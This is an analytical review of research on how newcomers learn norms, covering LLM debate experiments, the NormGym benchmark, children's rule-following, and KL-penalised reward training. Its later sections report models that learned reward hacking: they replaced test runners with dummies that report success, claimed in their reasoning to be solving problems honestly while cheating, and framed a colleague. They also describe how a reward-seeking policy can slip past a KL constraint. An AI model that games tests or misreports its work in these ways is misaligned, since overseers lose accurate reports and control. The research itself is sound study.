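But Wynn and colleagues infer continued copying from the drop in performance, rather than from a count of how many newcomers were still writing sonnets. Performance fell most for the modules and models that had copied most before. That fits continued copying, but it would also fit a module that responded to the limit by shortening its message and cut the required symbol along with the sonnet. Wynn and colleagues also write that the limit made models abandon both the task and the norm, and a model that gave up on the norm may have given up on the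 quirks too. The experiment shows that the limit hurt performance, but not whether it reduced copying.

The test also changed the limit and the quirks at the same time. The newcomer's standard instructions, printed in the appendix, already call for fewer than 200 words, so the longer quirks may have mattered more than the limit did. Several of the quirks are not obviously useless. Working through twelve numbered steps could plausibly help with a hard exam question, so dropping them is a different decision from dropping a sonnet. A clearer test would vary only the limit and report how often the newcomer copied the same quirks under each one.

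### NormGym

Li and colleagues put their newcomers in a grid world instead of a conversation. Their 50 norms fall into four families:

- access, such as leaving only by the left door
- procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns
- coordination, such as queuing in a zigzag
- allocation, such as filling seats from left to right

The newcomer spends 200 steps among agents that get a red cross for breaking the norm. It then takes its final written account of the norm into six test runs, three in the café where it learned and three in a setting it has not seen, such as a library.

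In each run the newcomer has two goals, typically to reach a counter or a seat and then to leave. Li and colleagues arranged the tests so that the shortest route breaks the norm. A newcomer can't comply by accident, though it could still comply by never moving, so a run counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation:

| Newcomer | Successful runs, familiar setting | Successful runs, new setting | Goals reached, familiar setting |
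|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B, the best of four small models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Planner that ignores norms | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The strong models reached most of their goals, so trouble getting around the café does not explain their limited learning of the norm. Most of what they learned about the norm carried over to a new setting, so they had learned more than a route.

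The order of the top two models is uncertain. Each model had only one learning period per norm, and every test of that norm relied on the account the model had written by the end of that period. Each model therefore had 50 largely independent trials, not 150, and an 11-point gap between two models could easily be due to chance.

The human score of 88% in both settings counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people attempted two norms each, so each of the 25 norms had about four attempts, and Li and colleagues kept the best. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a 41% chance would be enough for at least one of four attempts to succeed 88% of the time. The average person might therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5, or much better. Li and colleagues used the human results only to check that people could solve the tasks.

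NormGym measures whether a newcomer can discover a rule, but not whether it will follow one when doing so means giving up reward. The instructions state that reaching a goal earns 10 points and a violation loses 20, so a single violation cancels the points from both goals. Li and colleagues also trained one reinforcement learning agent for each norm under these rewards. These agents waited on about 55% of steps and reached few of their goals, whereas agents trained without the penalties reached nearly all of them and usually broke the norm.

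### What the newcomers wrote down

The stronger models' descriptions of the norm improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the newcomers kept breaking the norm and getting crosses. Taken at face value, the newcomers' reliance on their own violations is a bad sign for learning by imitation, in which a learner mostly sees other people complying.

But part of this reliance probably comes from the way Li and colleagues presented the evidence. The main text describes the model's memory as including a persistent record of observed violations, but the prompts in the appendix list only steps on which the newcomer was penalised, and keep at most five from outside the last ten steps. When the newcomer broke the norm, it also received a written notice in the prompt. When another agent broke the norm, the only sign was a red cross in that step's picture. The model had to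 notice the cross and mention it in its own reasoning to have a record of it later. In this set-up, even a model that learned equally well from both kinds of evidence would have learned more from its own violations.

The accounts also contained many rules that did not exist. Li and colleagues split each final account into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. Of the rules in Claude Opus 5's accounts, 43% were spurious, meaning that the norm neither stated nor implied them, and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. In one run, Opus correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added a route for leaving and several areas to keep out of. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote fewer rules, and about a third of them were at least partly correct. (It was marking its own accounts as well as its rivals'.)

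Claude Opus 5 thus had the best score but also inferred many rules that did not exist. Most of these probably did no harm, because a newcomer that wrongly avoids an area can still finish its task without a violation unless it needs to go through that area.

### How far the two papers disagree

Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol was only imitating the other agents. For eight norms on which it had succeeded in every test, they gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. If the norm was about how or when to move, the other agents all left by the same door. If it was about access or allocation, the other agents moved one step and then waited one step. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and did worse on the other two, both of which banned using a particular door.

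This seems to contradict the indiscriminate copying in the debate experiment. One difference is model size. The debate newcomer was very small and the largest model analysed inside a module was Gemma 4 31B, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol was among the strongest models that Li and colleagues tested. The four small models in NormGym learned almost nothing. But size alone may not explain the contrast, because in the debates the modules that followed the norm better also copied more quirks.

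The sanctions also differed in how much information they gave. NormGym's red cross appears on the step where an agent breaks the norm, so a newcomer that gets one while leaving through the bottom door has good evidence of the reason. "No response" applies to a whole message, which might have failed because of its length, its opening word, a missing symbol or anything else. NormGym's instructions also stated that the model's goal was to infer a social norm and that a red cross meant a violation. The debate newcomer had to discover that there was a norm, unless its module's prompt stated this.

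The habits also differed in how much they hindered a newcomer who copied them. An extra star in a message does not slow the newcomer down, but moving only on every other step roughly doubles the time it takes to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol may have ignored the habit because it was slow, without working out that nobody enforced it.

The NormGym test measured whether the newcomer finished without a violation, not whether it copied the others. A newcomer that copied their pauses could still have had a perfect score if it finished within 100 steps. Leaving by the same door as everyone else would have affected the score, but only because the newcomer's instructions already named the door it should use. The newcomer could therefore avoid copying the others' choice of door by following its instructions, which is easier than recognising that choice as a habit.

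The choice of norms also makes the result look better. Li and colleagues picked the eight norms because GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved them. It had failed more than half of the original tests, and an irrelevant habit would be most likely to mislead it on those. With so few norms, a result of six out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

The selection could also have worked against the model. The model may have succeeded on some of the eight by luck the first time, so it could have done worse on a second attempt even without the additional habit. Li and colleagues don't report such an attempt, so the two failures alone don't show that the habit caused them.

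One of those failures was on the rule against the bottom door. In the appendix, Li and colleagues write that the model seems to have "incorporate[d] the distractor directly" by treating the other agents' pauses as evidence of rules about queuing and right of way. In the main text, they write that the model never identified the distractor as the norm. Both can be true, since the model did not write that agents must move one step and wait one step. But it did build the pauses into a false norm and missed the real one, much as the debate modules did with "velmish".

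The two sets of results are therefore easier to reconcile than the headline claims are. In both, models treated irrelevant regularities as rules. In the debates, this showed up in the newcomer's messages because copying a quirk carried almost no penalty and the researchers counted it. In NormGym, it showed up mostly in what the models wrote, and it affected the score only when it led them to break the actual norm. The NormGym result shows that a strong model given clear sanctions can often find the enforced rule even when everyone around it also does something pointless, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can distinguish the rule from the pointless behavior.

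### What this can show about cloning

The newcomer in these experiments received the demonstrations as part of its input. Nobody trained a model on recordings of a group and then checked which of the group's habits it kept, which is the test the argument about inherited constraints needs.

The results are still relevant to cloning, because pretraining trains a model to predict how a text continues. If every earlier message from a speaker contains "velmish", the next one probably does too, whether or not anyone requires it. One would therefore expect a pretrained model to continue both the norm and the quirk. But developers train these models further after pretraining, and Direct Edit prompted the model to do something very like imitation, so we can't tell from the debates whether cloning caused the copying.

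Silly rules isolate learning on the spot by excluding everything the model already learned from human writing, but this means the tests also miss any human restraint it inherited. A model that can't work out a zigzag queue in 200 steps may still have learned a great deal about honesty from millions of texts in which people lie and others react. The experiments are a better guide to how a model would handle the unwritten rules of a particular office or online forum than to whether it has absorbed the norms that most people share.

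Li and colleagues came closest to testing cloning itself when they tried to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to be better at learning norms. For three of their four training methods, they first used supervised learning on recordings of language models that had finished their tasks without a violation. This is behavioural cloning from well-behaved demonstrators. They then rewarded the model for correct answers on one or two narrower tasks, and tested it on 17 norms that it had not seen in training:

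| What the rewards were for | Started with cloning | Successful runs | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | No | 0% | 23.5% |
| Judging whether another agent's move breaks the norm | No | 0% | 23.5% |
| Choosing an allowed and efficient move | Yes | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Picking the norm from a list | Yes | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Both choosing moves and judging others' moves | Yes | 13.7% | 44.1% |

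With three test runs for each norm, 13.7% is seven successes out of 51. The model did get much better at the narrower tasks. Its accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53% to 80%, or to 84% when it also practised choosing moves. Guessing would get about 50%. But the trained models hardly changed their accounts of the norm after seeing others obey or break it. They had learned to apply evidence about a norm when a question required it, but did not use the same evidence when they had to navigate a café on their own.

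Li and colleagues don't report how the model did after cloning and before the rewards, so it is hard to say what the cloning contributed. All three versions that started with cloning reached more goals than the untrained model, and the version that skipped cloning reached the same number as the untrained model. The rewards also differed between versions, so this is only a hint that the model may have learned more from its well-behaved demonstrators about reaching a goal than about finding out what the group forbids.

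## Whether a copied restraint holds when breaking it pays

Children lost nothing by following the rules they enforced on Max the puppet. When a three-year-old insists on one way of moving a snail shell, her protest is a poor guide to whether she would follow the rule if it kept her from getting something she wanted. Preschoolers copied a useless step less when it destroyed something valuable, but they also had a moral reason to skip it. Sharing is a better test because a child who breaks the norm ends up with more and has no moral reason to break it.

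Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won’t*, gave 102 children aged three to eight at the Boston Museum of Science four scented stickers each. They told 58 of the children that they could keep all four or put some in an envelope for another child, who would visit later. Afterwards they asked these children how many stickers someone else *should* have shared with them. The other 44 said how many they themselves should share, and guessed how many another child had left for them. In a second study, 59 new children predicted how many they would give away. These are the average answers, out of four stickers:

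| | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers children shared | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.71 |
| Stickers they predicted they would share | 0.94 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
| Stickers they said they should share | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stickers they said another child should share | 2.40 | 2.35 | 1.90 |
| Stickers they guessed another child had shared | 2.82 | 2.20 | 2.25 |

Children of every age thought that children should share about half their stickers, but the youngest gave away one in eight. Of the youngest, 70% shared less than they said another child should, compared with 24% of the seven- and eight-year-olds.

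The children said that they should share equally too, so they were not applying a double standard. They also did not expect others to be selfish, though Smith and colleagues note that the youngest may have been hoping for stickers when they guessed. Poor self-control does not seem to explain why the children shared less than they said they should. Children who did better at a test in which they had to say "night" when they saw a picture of the sun shared no more than others of the same age. The younger children also predicted correctly that they would keep most of the stickers, from which Smith and colleagues rightly conclude that their willpower had not failed at the last moment. But people can foresee their own weakness, as when they avoid buying biscuits because they know they would eat them, so the correct predictions do not rule out weak willpower altogether.

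Their own explanation is that children give the norm more weight as they get older. Among children who gave a clear reason for how they shared, 20% of the youngest group, 47% of the middle group and 81% of the oldest mentioned fairness or kindness. But the children gave these reasons after choosing, so the reasons may only describe the choice, since a child who had just kept four stickers could hardly say she wanted to be fair.

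The gap is less damning because only 11 of the youngest children had a real chance to share. The experimenter had also told them they could keep everything, so some may have seen sharing as kind but optional. Still, these children had probably heard about sharing many times, and four stickers were enough to outweigh that norm. A rule a child learns from watching one adult would have to be unusually strong to do better. The argument's second step, that children treat copied methods as binding, rests largely on what they say to others, and the sticker study shows that this can reveal little about what they will do themselves.

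### Forbidden toys

Young children do better with prohibitions. Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, followed 108 children in Iowa from 14 to 45 months. At each visit, mothers asked their child to tidy up toys (a "do") and told the child not to touch some very attractive toys on a low shelf (a "don't"). The researchers split the sessions into 30-second stretches. They distinguished willing compliance, such as moving on to the next pile of toys without a reminder, from half-hearted compliance, which lapsed without the mother's control. The figures are shares of these stretches:

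| Age | Tidying up willingly | Tidying up half-heartedly | Leaving the toys alone willingly | Leaving the toys alone half-heartedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 14% | 14% | 40% | 9% |
| 22 months | 21% | 27% | 78% | 9% |
| 33 months | 21% | 31% | 90% | 4% |
| 45 months | 29% | 32% | 85% | 4% |

For the forbidden toys, the researchers counted only periods that began when the child looked at, approached or talked about them, so the high figures come from times when the child was at least somewhat tempted.

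At 33 and 45 months, the mother then asked the child to finish tidying alone and left the room. The children eagerly picked up toys in only 20% of the ten-second intervals at 33 months and 26% at 45 months. At every age, she also repeated the ban, gave the child a dull sorting task and left for eight minutes. After the first minute, a stranger came in, played with three of the forbidden toys and left.

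Kochanska and colleagues published only relative scores for this test, so the results rank the children but don't show how many resisted. They also pooled the time before and after the stranger's visit. Separating the two periods would have shown whether a bad example weakens a rule the child already knows.

Still, children who had willingly left the toys alone in their mother's presence were more likely to do so in her absence than those who had complied half-heartedly. This held after the researchers controlled for how forcefully the mother used her authority and how interested the child was in the toys. The correlations were modest, at most 0.38. Willingness also did not carry over from one kind of demand to the other, so a child who willingly tidied up was not especially likely to leave the toys on the shelf alone. Kochanska and Aksan, in *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers'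 Conscience*, also found that willing compliance in toddlers predicted whether they kept rules at preschool age, and that half-hearted compliance did not.

Temperament seems to matter more for prohibitions than for tasks such as tidying. More fearful children were better at leaving the toys alone but no better at tidying. Children with more self-control also did better, mostly with the toys. That fits the earlier research summarised in *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules*, which linked self-control to keeping rules of conduct. Together, these findings suggest that self-control may help a child leave a toy alone without making her more generous.

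Prohibitions are thus hard to learn by watching but comparatively easy for small children to keep. This is encouraging for restraint in general, but less so for restraint learned by imitation, because the children's mothers had stated the ban, repeated it and enforced it for most of the session. The children did not have to infer it from their mothers never touching the shelf.

### What keeps people to a rule

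Adults and others have to enforce a rule for a long time before a child reliably keeps it. According to *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, young children comply with about 60% of parental interventions, and a parent who insists can nearly always get compliance, if necessary by picking the infant up and moving them. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* separates children who comply because they want to from children who comply to avoid punishment or earn a reward. Children who follow a rule only because of punishment and reward are likely to follow it less when these stop.

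Reputation can also help a copied restraint hold, since children conform more when someone is watching. But it is not always enough. The youngest children in the sticker study kept most of their stickers in full view of the experimenter.

Guilt makes breaking a rule unpleasant even when nobody is watching. Smith and colleagues describe research in which younger children expect someone who steals a toy to feel good, because he got what he wanted. By about eight, children often expect him to feel bad. Children in the sticker study began to share equally at about the same age, although this does not prove that one change caused the other.

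A child who corrects other people may find it harder to break the rule herself, since she has given them grounds to object. The evidence for this is thin, though, and most of the youngest children in the sticker study did not meet the standard they had set for someone else.

A demonstration alone provides none of these supports. A video of a woman who leaves a cash drawer alone does not show who would have caught her or how she would have felt after stealing. A language model can learn from text that thieves often feel guilty, and it can write a convincing apology. But it can predict guilt without having a reason not to steal, which matters once a developer starts rewarding it for results.

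### What reward training does to a clone

In reward training, the developer has the cloned model produce many outputs, scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. To stop the model drifting too far, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, so that training maximises

average of r(x) − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here r(x) is the reward for output x, π₀ is the clone, π is the new policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

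KL(π‖π₀) = sum over all x of π(x) × log(π(x) / π₀(x))

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and grows when the new policy often does things that the clone would rarely do. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, the best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(x) = π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The clone plays the part of a learner's initial beliefs, and the reward plays the part of evidence.

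Take the clone that shakes the sticker box once in a thousand turns, and suppose that shaking now earns one point more than anything else it could do. The training multiplies the odds of shaking by e^(1/β):

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Odds of shaking multiplied by | Probability of shaking after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

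If the clone had given shaking a probability of one in a billion, reward training with the weakest penalty in the table would raise it to only about 0.002%. If the clone had given shaking a probability of exactly zero, no reward could raise it. So a copied restraint can survive reward training, provided the clone had made the forbidden action extremely unlikely.

However, the penalty depends only on how often the clone would do something. It protects a verbal tic as strongly as a moral restraint if the clone shows both equally regularly. It also doesn't distinguish things that people refuse to do from things that never occurred to them, because the clone's probabilities don't record that difference.

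### When the clone is only an estimate of the person

Even a strict penalty only keeps the new policy close to the clone, not to the people the clone imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the difference between the clone and those people could matter a great deal.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence is not symmetrical. Cloning makes KL(person‖clone) small, which means that the clone gives a reasonable probability to whatever the person does. The penalty keeps KL(new policy‖clone) small. Neither limits KL(new policy‖person). If the person never shakes the box and the clone shakes it one time in a thousand, KL(person‖clone) is only 0.001, so the clone is a very good imitation by that measure. A new policy identical to the clone incurs no penalty, but KL(new policy‖person) is infinite because the new policy sometimes shakes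 the box and the person never does.

Their main theorem is about situations that have never come up before. If no demonstrator has ever had the chance to email the White House, for example, two hypotheses fit the recordings of their behavior equally well. One is that the demonstrators would still behave as usual if they got the chance. The other is that they would behave as usual until then, and from that point do whatever earns the most reward. The second hypothesis is odd, but a careful predictor has to give it some weight.

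The predictor in the theorem initially halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it, so a rival that needs 20 more bits starts with about a millionth of the ordinary hypothesis's weight. A reward-seeking policy can therefore switch to the rival's behaviour for a penalty of about 14, the natural logarithm of a million. It incurs this penalty roughly once. After the switch, the rival hypothesis predicts each further reward-seeking action, so those actions add almost nothing to the penalty.

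In the general version, a policy with nearly the highest possible reward exists whose total penalty, measured in bits, is at most about

K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the goal that the training rewards, E is the new event, and d is a small constant. The third term covers a number the program needs to search for a good enough policy. The amount of training data does not appear in the formula. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the safe limit on the penalty therefore grows extraordinarily slowly.

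The theorem assumes Solomonoff induction, a predictor that considers every hypothesis a program could express and that no computer can run. Real networks may give strange hypotheses far less weight, or more. The theorem also shows only that a harmful policy exists within the limit, not that training would find one. The result is alarming only if earning nearly the highest possible reward is dangerous and the agent is clever enough to work out how to earn it. The theorem does not contradict Cohen and Hutter's case that pure imitators are safe, because a pure imitator would act on the rival hypothesis only about as often as its tiny weight suggests, while the reward gives an agent a reason to seek out the unlikely behaviour.

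Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and a version trained with rewards wrote the teacher's. The teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive the reply sounded. An ordinary penalty for diverging from the original model was hard to set. Once the teacher had found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning anything. The researchers instead set a fixed limit on the teacher's KL divergence from the original model in each conversation.

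With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half a point each time, and the short turns left room for more of them. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself was likely to continue the pattern. With a budget of 10, the teacher used this strategy only part of the time.

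A budget of 10 allows a pattern that Mixtral would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher 85% of the time to the one trained with the smaller budget, and 89% of the time to the one trained with the larger budget.

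The experiment was small, with three runs at one budget and four at the other, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher had learned too little. A silent teacher breaks no important rule, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiment does not test whether the best-rewarded behaviour is generally simple to describe. It does show that a model can stay close to a clone by one measure while behaving in a way clearly unlike the people the clone imitates.

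Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious clone, which would give each action the lowest probability it has under any still-plausible hypothesis about the person. If the person would never do something under one of those hypotheses, its probability is zero and no reward can raise it. When the hypotheses disagree too much for the system to act, it asks a person. The system is like the children who kept Marky out of the green barn because nobody had mentioned it, except that it can ask about the barn. They prove that, as long as the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, staying close to this clone is at least as strict as staying close to the person. But nobody yet knows how to build one at a practical scale, and it could be tiresome if it asked often.

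### Rule-breaking after reward training

The best evidence from real models comes from reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as behaviour that maximises an imperfect measure while bypassing what it was meant to measure. For instance, a model training on programming problems, and rewarded when its programs pass some tests, may learn to make the tests report success without solving the problem.

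In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat in the company's training environments also began to misbehave elsewhere. The team had first trained the model on invented documents describing the cheats. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, list sabotage and cooperation with malicious users among the results. Three measures helped: preventing the cheating, giving the model more varied safety training, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable there.

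Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute with models that anyone can download. In one version, the instructions described three ways to cheat and told the model not to use them. Two of the four models, from the Olmo family, had been through supervised fine-tuning but no reward training, so this is a fairly direct test of a cloned policy under a ban. All four models learned to cheat at two or more of the three penalty strengths tested, one of which was zero. The strongest was β = 0.02, so a much stronger penalty might have made the ban hold.

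Models trained with the penalty still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning more often included claims that they were solving the problem honestly. Golechha and colleagues found this most often at the higher penalty strength. One possible explanation is that the penalty preserved an honest programmer's way of writing but not the honesty, because the wording takes up far more of the output than the cheat does.

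The damage outside programming was uneven. In the worst runs with the ban, Olmo models framed a colleague in 18% to 27% of trials of a test designed to tempt them, but their overall misalignment scores were only about 4% to 6%. For comparison, Golechha and colleagues trained models in the same way with the cheats disabled. Most of the cheating models did worse than these on at least some tests.

Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied programming tasks, told their models nothing about how to cheat and applied no penalty. Both models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, found cheats on their own. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and sometimes replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The cheating carried over to new tasks, including a chess game against a strong program, though less reliably than the researchers expected. On tests of wider misbehaviour,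 the models scored about the same as before training.

Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov added a warning that cheating was a clear sign of a "broken, misaligned model" and that the model must never consider it. Cheating dropped briefly and then recovered, and the models never mentioned the warning in their reasoning. This was a hard test for a ban, because the models had already learned that cheating was rewarded. The finding also counts against one explanation of the Anthropic result, that a model that breaks a rule it knows to be important comes to see itself as a rule-breaker in general. Breaking this very emphatic rule made almost no difference to results on the other tests. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their models had learned a set of tricks rather than a new character, but say their training may have been too weak to produce one.

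More imitation before the rewards begin may not repair the problem. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training models on synthetic documents, meant to give them better beliefs, did not protect them against the wider misbehaviour that can follow from reward hacking. During 2026, developers also reported that some of their agents had exceeded their authorised scope, but the cause is unclear from these reports.

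None of these experiments measures a particular human restraint just after cloning and again after reward training. They mostly test bans that researchers wrote into the instructions, and a model may give these up more easily than a restraint it absorbed from millions of texts. Even so, the models gave up the restraint that blocked the reward much more consistently than the others. Yudelson and Ivanov's models did not start framing a colleague, but doing so would have earned no reward in their training, so this is weak evidence of what they would do if it were rewarded.
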